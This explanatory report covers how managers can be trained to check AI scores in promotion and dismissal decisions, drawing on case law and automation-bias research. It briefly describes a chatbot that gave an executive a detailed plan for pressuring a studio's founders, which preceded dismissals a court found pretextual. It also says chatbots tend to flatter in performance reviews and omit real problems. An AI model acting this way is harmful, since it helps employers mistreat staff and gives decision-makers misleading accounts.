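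*Mobley v. Workday* avoids the arbitration problem because job applicants hadn't signed agreements with Workday, whose software many employers use to screen them. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join a nationwide collective action on the age claim. Workday denies the allegations, and Black reports that the action was still pending in July 2026. The case may help decide when a vendor is liable for its scores, but because it concerns hiring, it can't show what happens to a manager who knew the employee and still followed the score.

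### Houston's secret teacher scores

The clearest US ruling on using scores to dismiss people concerns schoolteachers. From the 2011–12 school year to 2015–16, Houston's school district gave heavy weight to "value-added" scores in evaluations that it could use to dismiss teachers. These scores estimate a teacher's effect on pupils' test results by comparing the results with a statistical model's predictions. Courthouse News reports that the district announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

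SAS Institute, a software company, calculated the scores with a system called EVAAS and treated the algorithm as a trade secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could check the calculation. The Houston Federation of Teachers sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers, according to Education Week (2017). One of them, Daniel Santos, had won awards for his teaching, but EVAAS rated him ineffective.

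As public employees with a legal right to their jobs, the teachers had the constitutional right to due process recognised in *Loudermill*, which includes enough information to challenge the reasons for a dismissal. In its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas described the tension between this right and a company's understandable secrecy about its algorithm.

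Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith ruled on 4 May 2017 that the due-process claim could go to trial. Anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong, and a teacher had no meaningful way to find out without the data and method. The district also resisted correcting individual errors, because rerunning the analysis for one teacher could change everyone else's score. Smith reasoned that if a public employer can't reconcile a secret algorithm with due process, a court should strike down the policy of using it to dismiss people, not force SAS to reveal its secrets.

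The teachers lost their other main argument, that EVAAS was so inaccurate that using it was irrational. The Constitution lets governments use imprecise measures, so a public employer may rely on a fairly inaccurate score, but employees must be able to check any score it uses, however accurate.

The district settled the case in October 2017, before trial, and agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers for as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said this ended the practice in Houston because none of the district's contractors could or would meet the court's standard. The settlement did not forbid other uses of the scores.

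The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and its reasoning doesn't apply to most private employers, but a vendor's secrecy can still hurt them. An insurer that can't find out how its readiness score works will struggle to convince a jury that the score was a good reason to reject Priya. In a disparate-impact case, the insurer would have to prove that the score is job-related.

### Redundancy scores in Britain

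British employees with two years' service (six months from 1 January 2027) have a right not to be unfairly dismissed, whether or not anyone discriminated. An employer that needs fewer people can lawfully make some redundant, but it must act reasonably in choosing them. British employers have long used scoring tables to make that choice, so tribunals already have rules for scores, which apply whether a person or a program calculated them.

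Tribunals don't normally re-mark the scores. In *British Aerospace v Green* (1995), the company had selected 530 of about 7,000 workers for dismissal, and the Court of Appeal refused to let some of them see the assessments of people who had stayed. An employer generally had to show only that it had set up a good system of selection and applied it fairly. This makes it hard to win by arguing that a score should have been 60 instead of 55.

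Employers often lose these claims because they don't explain the score or let the employee challenge it. In *Pinewood Repro v Page* (2010), a company wouldn't tell an employee why he had received lower marks than his colleagues for ability and flexibility. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld a finding of unfair dismissal because fair consultation includes giving employees enough explanation to respond. A manager who can only repeat an AI ranking to an employee would have the same problem.

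A dismissal can be fair even if the employer explains the employee's scores late, provided someone can still change the result. In *Haycocks v ADP RPO* (2024), an employer ranked 16 recruiters on 17 criteria and dismissed the one who came last. He saw his scores only during his internal appeal. The Court of Appeal restored a finding that the dismissal was fair, because the internal appeal had let him challenge the scores properly.

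In the British case *Eversheds Legal Services v de Belin* (2011), a law firm compared two lawyers partly on how quickly clients paid for their work. One was on maternity leave and had no current figure, so the firm gave her the maximum score for that measure. Her male colleague lost his job by half a point. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that this was sex discrimination against him because the firm could have protected her without disadvantaging him, for example by measuring both lawyers over the last period when she was at work.

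The same method would suit Dana. Measuring everyone's attendance over the weeks they were due at work would make up for her operation without putting the next person on the list at a disadvantage, as giving her full marks would. If her condition counts as a disability in Britain, she could also challenge a dismissal resulting from absences it caused, and her employer would have to show that the dismissal was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

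Courts and tribunals have rarely ruled on automated redundancy scores. Three make-up artists lost their jobs at an Estée Lauder company in Britain after a selection process that included an automated video interview. They challenged their dismissals, saying nobody had properly explained how the software assessed them. The company settled in 2022, before a tribunal could decide whether such a score was fair.

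## What managers should be taught to do

A manager who can explain a decision from the employee's own work is easier to defend in court than one who can only repeat a score, and is more likely to notice when the score is wrong. A course can teach managers to work in this order:

1. Fix the criteria for the decision and how much each one counts.
2. Write a provisional assessment from primary evidence (the work itself, files and witness accounts) before opening the output.
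3. Open the output and check what it measures and what it omits.
4. Look into any disagreement between the two.
5. Where dismissal is possible, hear the employee.
6. Decide.
7. Write reasons that would still support the decision if someone deleted the score.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on real promotions or dismissals, and the evidence for the individual steps varies in strength.

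### Before opening the score

Managers should set criteria before they see the scores because people tend to adjust criteria to suit the person they already prefer. In *Constructed Criteria*, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had participants assign men and women to jobs that people associate with one sex. Participants saw the same strengths in male and female applicants, but decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of the favoured sex had. When they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared. The study didn't involve scores, but a manager who has just seen who closed the most claims could easily decide that the job needs speed.

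The provisional assessment can be short, with a rating on each criterion, the evidence behind it and how sure the manager is. Without this assessment, nobody can tell later how much the score changed the manager's judgement. The manager has to base it on the work rather than on memory. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, warns in Carrier Management (2025) that bosses remember imperfectly and may give recent events too much weight when they review a long period. A manager should therefore read files from every part of the year.

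How the manager picks those files also matters. *AI Can Evaluate Staff. Should It?* (Sweeney, 2026) describes Tailor Brands, a company where AI scores every customer-support conversation and managers usually read each employee's highest- and lowest-scoring ones. This quickly shows whether the extreme scores make sense. But the AI's scores also determine the sample, so nobody reads a conversation that contains a serious mistake but received an average score. A random sample avoids this problem, though a small one can still mislead. If one in ten of Dana's files contained a serious error, a random sample of ten would include none of them about 35% of the time.

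This step takes a lot of time in a layoff because the manager doesn't yet know which rows are red, so someone has to assess all fifty people in Dana's department. At 45 minutes each, that takes 37.5 hours, or a full working day for each of five team leaders. Some leaders rate more harshly than others, so two of them should assess a few of the same people.

Managers may be tempted to review only some people closely. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruitment case study in which a manager had been trained to review every candidate's score, but concentrated on the "green" candidates and only glanced at the "red" ones before rejecting them. The regulator treated those rejections as solely automated. In a layoff, managers are more likely to concentrate on the red employees and ignore the rest, so the score alone determines who keeps their job.

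Some products are designed to show managers the AI's label first. Rippling, a payroll company, sells a system that analyses new employees' first 90 days of work and labels them "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". According to Carrier Management, managers can then respond with a thumbs up or thumbs down. An employer that buys such a system can still require managers to write down their own label before seeing the system's.

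### Comparing the two and giving reasons

After opening the output, the manager can work through the earlier questions about its target, reliability and false flags. According to Data Protection Report, the UK regulator wanted employers in 2019 to train reviewers in healthy scepticism and give them a sense of how often a system could be wrong. A local error rate is the most useful, because a general warning that AI makes mistakes doesn't help a manager decide how closely to check the output.

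When a manager's assessment and the score disagree, the manager should check the inputs first, because a wrong absence record is easier to settle than an argument about someone's potential. The manager should then look for relevant facts the tool didn't have. If neither explains the gap and the manager's view is only a general impression, the manager should usually adjust the assessment towards the score.

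Managers should also make a brief check when the score agrees with their own view. If they wrote the appraisals that the tool uses, the score may just repeat their own opinion.

Managers should hold the hearing before they decide whether to terminate an employee, because afterwards they will have a decision to defend. The employee needs to see the evidence as well as the score or ranking, with enough notice to respond. Managers should also ask the employee what the records leave out. Candidates for promotion don't need this kind of hearing, but they can check the facts that the manager will use to compare them.

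"She ranked 43rd" would fail the test in the last step. "In the weeks she worked, she closed a fifth fewer claims than colleagues with similar files, and coaching made no difference" would pass, if it were true. The manager can use the same data that went into the score, but has to name the fact and know that it is right. People can write good reasons for a conclusion they took from a score, so this test can't show that the manager thought independently, and the provisional assessment is meant to guard against that problem.

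### When the manager can't follow the usual order

Many managers see the score before they assess the employee because it is on a dashboard they open every morning. They can't rely on deciding to ignore it, since they may not notice its influence. It is better to have a colleague who hasn't seen the score assess the same evidence against the same criteria. If no one is available, the manager should record having seen the score, then go through the criteria one at a time and write down what supports a higher rating and what supports a lower one. This is a weaker check because the same person argues both sides. The employer could prevent the problem by hiding each score until the manager has saved an assessment.

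A manager who took over the team last month may have no more information about an employee than the tool does. Tiffany Keller Hansbrough, who studies leadership at Binghamton University, tells Sweeney that AI shouldn't write comments on someone's performance, partly because "AI didn't see the performance." The new manager didn't see it either, so they should ask people who did for specific incidents, preferably before those people see the score, and read more of the employee's work themselves. If that isn't enough, they should postpone the decision or pass it to someone better placed to make it. A half-hour chat with the employee is no substitute, because if the inputs are right and the score suits the decision, the score is probably better evidence than the manager's impression from the chat.

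Other managers have no authority to depart from the output. They should find this out at the start by asking who can change the result and by what deadline. They can then send their evidence to that person and state in writing that they did not make the decision. Training can't give them this authority, and a manager who signs off on the decision anyway hides the problem from the employer. The signature also wouldn't count as human involvement under California's privacy regulations or the ICO's draft guidance.

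### Three candidates for one post

Suppose the insurer needs a leader for a new team that will handle disputed claims and train six new starters. Three people apply. Tom has a promotion-readiness score of 74, Elena 72 and Priya 70. The tool bases these scores on claims closed, audit results and past appraisals, and has no data on coaching.

A manager who reasons poorly opens the ranking and writes: "Tom has the highest readiness score and is a strong performer. I considered the others, but they are less ready." Only the score separates Tom from the other two, and very weakly. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.65, and the errors follow bell curves, the chance that Tom is truly the best of the three is about 45%, compared with 32% for Elena and 23% for Priya. Tom is the most likely to be the best, but there is about a 55% chance that one of the others is better,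 even at what the score measures. Choosing Priya because she "feels like a natural leader" would be no improvement.

A manager who reasons well decides what the job requires before seeing the ranking, giving coaching 50% of the weight, accuracy on disputed claims 30% and planning the team's work 20%. The evidence is audited files, the work plans each candidate made while standing in for a team leader, and an exercise in which each candidate coaches a new starter through the same difficult claim. Two colleagues rate the exercise separately.

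At first, the manager rates Elena 2 out of 5 for accuracy, remembering two bad errors in October. The tool's audit component scores all three candidates about the same. The manager checks the year's audits and finds five serious errors in 60 disputed files for Elena and six in 60 for each of the others. October was unusual, so the manager should accept the tool's result on this point. The manager raises Elena's accuracy rating to 4.

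| Criterion | Weight | Tom | Elena | Priya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Accuracy on disputed claims | 0.3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning the team's work | 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.3 |

The correction raises Elena's total from 2.7 to 3.3 and moves her from third place to second, which would matter if Priya turned the job down. Priya also comes first if all three criteria count equally, so the result doesn't depend on the exact weights. But her coaching affects the result, and one exercise is weak evidence of how well she coaches. The manager therefore talks to handlers each candidate has previously trained, and their accounts agree with the exercise.

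The written reasons could read: "Half of this job is training new starters. Two assessors separately rated Priya the best coach on the same exercise, and the people she trained confirm it. All three candidates are about equally accurate. Tom is better at planning work, so Priya will need support with that." These reasons justify the choice without using the readiness score.

Benson, Li and Shue's research on promotions in sales jobs gives some support for weighting this sort of skill. Quartz's *Your hotshot coworker would be a terrible boss, and research proves it*, citing the 2018 version of the research, reports that sales rose 30% under managers who had made double the joint sales before their promotion. This is a correlation in one kind of work, so the insurer would have to check whether coaching ability predicts good team leaders in its own departments.

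### A flag after medical leave

Luis, another claims handler at the insurer's US office, has a target of eight claims a day, or 1,000 over 125 working days. The tool flags anyone below 90% of target for possible termination. Luis closed 820 claims, or 82% of his target. During that time he took days off under the Family and Medical Leave Act for medical treatment.

A tool that doesn't know Luis took leave counts every day of it as a day on which he closed nothing. Poor reasoning about his score can still sound principled: "Luis missed his target by 18%. Everyone has the same target, and the tool doesn't know who took leave, so it can't be biased against him." The federal rule in eCFR's *Protection for employees who request leave or otherwise assert FMLA rights* bars employers from holding protected leave against someone, even under "no fault" attendance policies, which penalise absences whatever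 the reason.

A sympathetic manager might cancel the flag because Luis has been ill. That happens to be the right result, but the manager hasn't found out how Luis performed and will have no method for the next case.

A better approach is to recalculate the target. The Employer Handbook's *Employers must adjust employee performance standards to avoid penalizing employees* gives the example of a worker with a monthly quota of 100 widgets. If the worker spends half the month on protected leave, the quota should be 50. The personnel system shows that Luis took eight days of leave, which leaves 117 working days and a target of 936 claims. He completed 820, or 88% of the target, so he is still just below the line.

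A manager who stopped there might dismiss him. At the hearing, Luis says he took 20 days of leave and produces emails in which his team leader approved the 12 days that never reached the system. The manager confirms those days with payroll. The target for 105 days is 840, and Luis reached 98% of it, so there is no longer any reason for the flag. The manager closes the case and tells whoever runs the tool, because it will flag other people on leave in the same way.

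A similar dispute reached the Seventh Circuit, a US appeals court, in *Wayland v. OSF Healthcare System* (2024). Marianne Wayland, who managed about 30 people at a healthcare provider, said she had missed about 30 of 150 working days on approved leave, while a personnel officer said she had missed ten. Her employer told her she had "no choice" but to meet its recently tightened deadlines. It later placed her on an improvement plan without warning her that her job was at risk, and dismissed her about a month into it. The court voted two to one to send the case back for trial, because a jury that believed her figures could find that the employer had unlawfully failed to adjust its expectations.

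The dissenting judge argued that Wayland had taken nearly all her leave before 2019, whereas she lost her job over her performance under a plan that began in May 2019. The majority didn't accept that this settled the case, but managers should still compare the dates of the leave with the period the output covers, because leave in November can't explain a low count in May.

The manager should sometimes accept a flag like this one. If Luis had closed only 600 claims, he would have reached 71% of the corrected target, and his leave would not explain the gap. The manager would then accept that Luis's output was low and ask why. Dismissal could still be the wrong response if his files were harder or he had a health problem that called for adjustments at work.

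### What real instructions tell managers

JPMorgan lets supervisors use an internal chatbot to help write performance reviews. According to Carrier Management, the bank warns in its guidelines that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment" and forbids using AI tools to assign performance scores or make pay or promotion decisions. The rule is clear and easy to remember, but a company that copied it would want it to cover dismissals too.

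The rule limits what the chatbot may decide but doesn't require supervisors to form their own view before using it. A supervisor could have the chatbot turn a few notes into a glowing review, then choose a high score to match. The supervisor would have set the score, as the rule requires, but the chatbot's review would have largely determined it. Chatbots also tend to flatter, so the review may leave out real problems.

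The University of North Carolina at Charlotte's *What Not to Do When Using AI for Employee Evaluations* prohibits evaluators from entering confidential details, letting AI inflate someone's performance, pasting in text without reviewing it, relying on AI to determine ratings or decisions, or using it to critique coworkers or other supervisors. The university's *How Managers Can Use AI to Support Employee Appraisals* (2026) encourages managers to use Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot through their university accounts, and suggests uses such as organising notes and drafting goals.

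The ban on inflated praise is a useful addition because it deals with an error that benefits the employee and that few people would report. The privacy advice is harder to follow. UNC Charlotte's *General Tips for Managers Using AI Effectively* (2026) tells managers to leave out names and personnel issues, but also to input their own notes and the employee's self-appraisal, which are full of personnel issues. Removing the name may not help much, since anyone in Dana's department would recognise the claims handler who was away for six weeks after an operation.

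Lawyers pay more attention to the order in which managers and AI do the work. In Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), David Walton of the law firm Fisher Phillips advises employers to start with content a person has written, rather than have AI produce the review from a pile of notes. Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, are stricter about misconduct cases in Britain. They say the manager should personally review the evidence and decide which allegations to uphold and why before using a chatbot, and should use it only to draft the letter.

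| Instruction | What AI may do | What AI may not do | When the manager forms a view |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Help write reviews | Set scores, decide pay or promotion | No order reported |
| UNC Charlotte | Organise notes, draft text and goals | Determine ratings or decisions | No set order |
| Rhodes and Hornsey, misconduct | Draft the outcome letter | Assess guilt | Before using AI |
| ICO draft guidance | Inform a decision | Decide alone without safeguards | Before the decision takes effect |

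Rhodes and Hornsey's order is the safest for a chatbot, but it can't apply unchanged to a layoff score, because the manager has to compare the score with the provisional assessment before deciding. The ICO's looser timing would let a manager start from the score, as long as the later review could really change the result.

### Managers who ask a chatbot privately

A manager may consult a personal ChatGPT account without telling anyone. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026) reports that employees learned through shared accounts that their boss had been asking ChatGPT about hiring and firing. This is one anecdote, but a court case from the same year shows how much such conversations can matter.

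Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio behind the game Subnautica. It promised the studio's two founders and chief executive control of operations, and up to $250 million more if revenue was high enough. By 2025 a large payment looked likely. According to *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy* (Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger), Krafton's lawyers warned its chief executive that dismissing the three for cause wouldn't cancel the payment. He then asked a chatbot, which Fortune (2026) identifies as ChatGPT. It first replied that the payment would be "difficult to cancel", but then gave him a detailed plan for putting pressure on the studio. Krafton followed most of the plan and dismissed all three executives.

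In March 2026, a Delaware judge ruled that Krafton had no valid cause under the contract and gave the studio's chief executive his job back. She quoted the conversations at length as evidence that Krafton's stated reasons were a pretext. Krafton's chief executive admitted at trial that he had deleted some of the logs. The company had also replaced the one reason in its termination letters with two new ones, and the judge rejected both. The case depended on an unusual contract, so it is a limited guide to when an ordinary dismissal is lawful, but any manager's questions to a chatbot could reveal a motive in the same way.

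British tribunals can also see managers' conversations with chatbots. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains that the parties must normally exchange all relevant documents, which could include a prompt and its answer. In a misconduct case, the tribunal asks whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty and had reasonable grounds for that belief. Rhodes and Hornsey warn that a manager who asked a chatbot to assess guilt may have trouble proving either. Tughans' *AI in employment disputes* gives the example of a manager who uploads the company's legal advice to a public chatbot and asks whether to dismiss someone. The company could then lose its right to keep that advice confidential.

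A complete ban would be simple, but many managers already use chatbots for this work and some would go on doing so secretly. Acas, Britain's workplace advisory service, recommends clear policies and checking outputs for accuracy, tone and bias. For promotions and dismissals, a workable policy would need these rules:

- Use only the employer's approved tool, and never enter medical details or legal advice.
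- Don't ask a chatbot to rate, rank or choose people, or whether to dismiss someone.
- Use it for drafting only after deciding. Put the decision and the evidence in the prompt, and check every statement in the draft against the file.
- Don't rephrase the question until the answer agrees with you.
- If you have already asked, keep the conversation and tell the personnel department. Treat the answer as an output, and have someone who hasn't seen it assess the evidence.

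The last rule will work only if managers can own up without automatic punishment. Otherwise they have a reason to delete the conversation, which makes things worse for everyone if the case reaches court.

### Why a quota of overrides would be a mistake

An employer worried about rubber-stamping might require managers to override, say, 10% of a tool's outputs. Suppose four of 100 outputs are wrong, and careful managers correct three of them. To meet the quota, they must override seven more. Unless one of those seven is the remaining error, they will turn seven correct outputs into wrong ones and finish with eight errors, compared with four if they had accepted every output.

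Managers would also choose which seven cases to override. Some would pick cases where little was at stake, and others would help people they liked. In Hoffman's hiring study, the managers who made the most exceptions got worse results, and they had no target to meet. In a layoff, each unnecessary override also means someone else loses their job.

A maximum number of times managers may depart from the AI's outputs would be just as arbitrary. If a coding error had lowered the scores of everyone who took leave, managers might need to do so thirty times in a month.

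A manager who agrees with the system may still have reviewed the case properly. In the ICO's lateness example, the manager followed the system's flag, and the ICO still counted the involvement as meaningful. To find out whether managers are checking, an employer can give a second reviewer a random mix of cases in which managers agreed with or overrode the system, hide the scores and the first manager's decisions, and see how often the second reviewer reaches the same decision from the evidence.

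## Whether training changes what managers do

A manager who has learned the seven steps may still approve a layoff list too quickly to follow them. Nobody appears to have tested training in a controlled trial with managers deciding real promotions or dismissals. The nearest experiments involve doctors, online volunteers, people running a simulated control system, and personnel staff choosing between candidates. They provide more evidence for practice on the tool's mistakes and for changing how managers receive its output than for lessons and warnings.

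### Warnings and general courses

The simplest training is to warn managers that the tool can be wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Other experiments, some older than the review, suggest that this conclusion is about right for warnings but too pessimistic about some other kinds of training.

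In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues told the professionals using the generic system that it took gender and nationality into account, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They told those using the fair system that relying on it would not. Both groups followed the advice equally often, so the warning did not make people warier of the generic system than of the fair one. It may still have had some effect, since no group used the generic system without it.

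A warning that stays on the screen has a similar weakness. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a trial in which 400 people answered law-school logic questions and estimated quantities from images. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting that showed where the model was uncertain, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. All three made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve *appropriate reliance*, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI badly. A disclaimer on the insurer's spreadsheet might likewise make managers doubt a sound score as much as they doubt Dana's.

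Longer courses don't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, than those who saw error-free advice. The training didn't stop the errors from affecting their diagnoses, but the trial can't show whether it helped, because every doctor had taken the course.

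The study of personnel staff closest to this question is *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025), an experiment with 410 human resources managers based in Germany. The managers compared a basic recruiting dashboard with versions that also showed the most important factors, what would have changed the result, or a summary of the model's criteria. The researchers examined how the managers' AI literacy affected their opinion of the explanations and how accurately they understood them. Managers need that understanding to check what an output measures, but they can understand a dashboard and still accept a wrong recommendation.

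A ten-minute tutorial on one tool's known weaknesses, such as how it counts leave, would give managers more specific things to look for than a general course, though they might then overlook faults that the tutorial left out. No experiment seems to have tested such a tutorial with managers.

### Practice on cases where the tool fails

Elin Bahner, Dietrich Manzey and colleagues in Berlin tested a more demanding kind of training in two experiments in 2008. Each had 24 participants, who ran a simulated industrial process with an automated aid for finding faults.

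In one experiment, the researchers exposed some trainees to rare failures of the aid. Those trainees later checked its advice more thoroughly, although they still didn't check everything. People who followed a false diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

In the other experiment, reported in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, some trainees saw the aid miss faults, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who saw the misses relied less on the alarm and made fewer errors of omission. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than the others did, and made just as many errors of commission.

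Practice therefore worked better than a warning, but only against the kind of failure people had practised on. A course built around cases like Dana's, where the score is too low, may not teach managers to look for a good candidate whom the tool left off a promotion shortlist, so they need to practise on both kinds of failure.

Applying these results to personnel decisions requires some caution, because the groups were tiny and a fault in a simulated plant has a definite answer. A manager who dismisses the wrong person may never find out. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, professionals complained that they got no feedback on whether their own decisions or the AI's had been right. A trainer would have to supply that feedback with past cases whose errors are already known.

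Long job experience is a poor substitute for this practice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A senior manager who has seen no mistakes from a tool all year is in a similar position, but usually has less clear evidence than a mammogram.

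### Changing when the output appears

An employer can also change when managers see the AI's output, without teaching them anything new. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think* with 199 online participants. Each saw pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

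Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think first. One design had them answer before seeing the suggestion and then let them change their answer, another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it when they clicked a button. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

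| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the three designs reduced the share of people who followed it from 64% to 48%, but people still did far worse on these questions than those who had no AI. The overall result barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with the three designs, compared with 72% when they saw the suggestion at once, which offset most of the improvement on questions where the AI was wrong.

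In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation did no better than people who had to wait 30 seconds for it or click to see it. This weakens the case for having managers write a provisional assessment before they open a score, though the paper cites an earlier study in which people made better decisions when they answered first. Unlike a delay, a written assessment also leaves a record of how much the manager's judgment changed after seeing the score.

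With the three designs, only people who enjoy mental effort got significantly better at giving the complete answer, including the replacement ingredient, on questions the AI got wrong. Participants also gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. An employer that chose its procedure based on managers' feedback could easily pick the least effective one.

The meal task was short and paid little, and mistakes harmed nobody. Managers may think harder when someone's job is at stake, but they also have more reasons to go along with a score, such as fear of blame. The size of the effect in the meal task is therefore a poor guide to its size in a workplace.

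*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT recommendations, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings and traffic lights were based on the average rating from three other AI models. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

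Both groups had AI training, so the cues added something the training had not. They showed doctors which recommendations to doubt, which a general disclaimer doesn't do. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. The cues would also be hard to copy for layoffs. Three more models using the insurer's attendance figures would probably produce a score similar to Dana's, because none of them would have data on her operation. A cue that flagged anyone with recorded leave, missing data or a recent change of role would be cruder but more useful.

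### Lessons from rater and diversity training

For decades, employers have trained managers to rate people, and the best-supported method is frame-of-reference training. The trainer defines each part of the job and describes what poor, average and good performance look like. Managers then rate sample performances, compare their ratings with experts' and discuss the differences. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and found that the method makes ratings more accurate.

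The benefit may be smaller than those studies imply. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, point out that many of them lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easy for the training to look effective. In their stricter comparison, repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. People in the Berlin experiments also learned by doing the task.

This evidence applies well to one part of a promotion or termination decision, the provisional assessment that a manager writes from primary evidence. Managers who share a standard for "good coaching" should rate Tom, Elena and Priya more consistently. The evidence applies less well to how managers respond when a score contradicts their assessment, because rater training doesn't normally include such a score. Rater training also doesn't remove managers' motives for distorting ratings. The supervisors in Rilke and Sliwka's typing experiment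 inflated their ratings when a bonus depended on them, and understanding the rating scale better wouldn't have changed that.

Diversity training offers the best evidence on how long training effects last. *A Meta-Analytical Integration of Over 40 Years of Research on Diversity Training* (Bezrukova, Spell and colleagues) combined 260 samples and found an average effect of 0.38 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person at about the 65th percentile of untrained people. The effects were largest for how people felt about the training and what they learned from it, and smaller for behaviour and attitudes.

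Knowledge gained in training lasted and sometimes grew, but changes in attitude faded. Researchers who followed up did so about seven months later on average. Training worked better when it continued over a significant period, taught skills as well as awareness, and was combined with other measures.

Diversity training provokes stronger feelings than a course on software, so their effects may fade at different rates. The pattern is still a warning for employers that train managers once and then hold promotion rounds every year. By the next round, a manager may still remember that leave can lower a score but no longer check the leave record. A short practice session just before each round would address that better than a longer course when the manager is hired. Layoffs are less predictable, so the employer would have to make the practice part of the layoff process.

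### The objection that human oversight promises too much

Some critics think better training is the wrong remedy. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and found two faults. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. The policies also lend legitimacy to flawed tools, because agencies and vendors can point to the person who was supposed to catch the errors.

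On this view, a trained manager could make the insurer's layoff list more dangerous, because the insurer can buy the tool, train its managers and assume they will deal with any problems. If no person were checking the list, someone might have asked whether a formula that counts medical leave as absence should be used to rank employees at all.

Two ideas from 2019 explain how this happens. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, examined border police, content moderators and drivers of partly automated cars, who all had formal responsibility for decisions they could barely influence. He cites an estimate that an EU border guard has an average of 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate. To identify this rubber-stamping, his "quasi-automation", he proposes looking at seven things:

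- how much time the person has
- how well qualified they are for the task
- how much liability they carry if it goes wrong
- what support they get
- whether they must adapt to the system, or it serves them
- whether they have all the relevant information
- whether they have authority to change the result, and regularly do so

A course can directly improve only the second. Dana's manager could get full marks and still have three minutes per employee and a spreadsheet that doesn't include the audited files.

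The third item, liability, is unusual because more of it is a bad sign. Wagner argues that when someone carries heavy liability for a system's failures, the organisation may have put them there mainly to take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, reached a similar conclusion from accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. Unlike a car's crumple zone, her "moral crumple zone" protects the machine instead of the person. Training can add to this unfairness because, after a wrongful dismissal, an employer can more easily blame a manager who passed the course than one who never took it, even if neither had time to read the employee's file.

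Regulators have begun to accept part of the criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns that simply adding a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing wrongful or harmful outcomes (EDPS, 2025). It wants organisations to structure oversight around the limits of both the system and the people overseeing it.

### Changing the job along with the training

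Most experiments on oversight hold the reviewer's working conditions fixed, but an employer can change them. It can give managers 45 minutes per employee instead of three, and let them change a result without a director's approval. It can drop any rule that requires reasons only from managers who depart from the score. It can also hide the score until a manager has saved an assessment.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without it. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the result and were paid to finish quickly. The survey suggests that people often follow bad advice because they have no incentive to check it.

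However, the radiologists were also experts doing a familiar task, and most of them still followed wrong suggestions. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were paid according to how well the people they chose performed, and they didn't distinguish fair advice from biased advice. Most of them would have earned more by following either system than they did by making their own choices. Pay for accuracy can therefore encourage people to accept a biased tool, as long as the tool is accurate on average. An employer that wants managers to catch unfair outputs has to reward them specifically for doing so, or at least stop penalising them for it.

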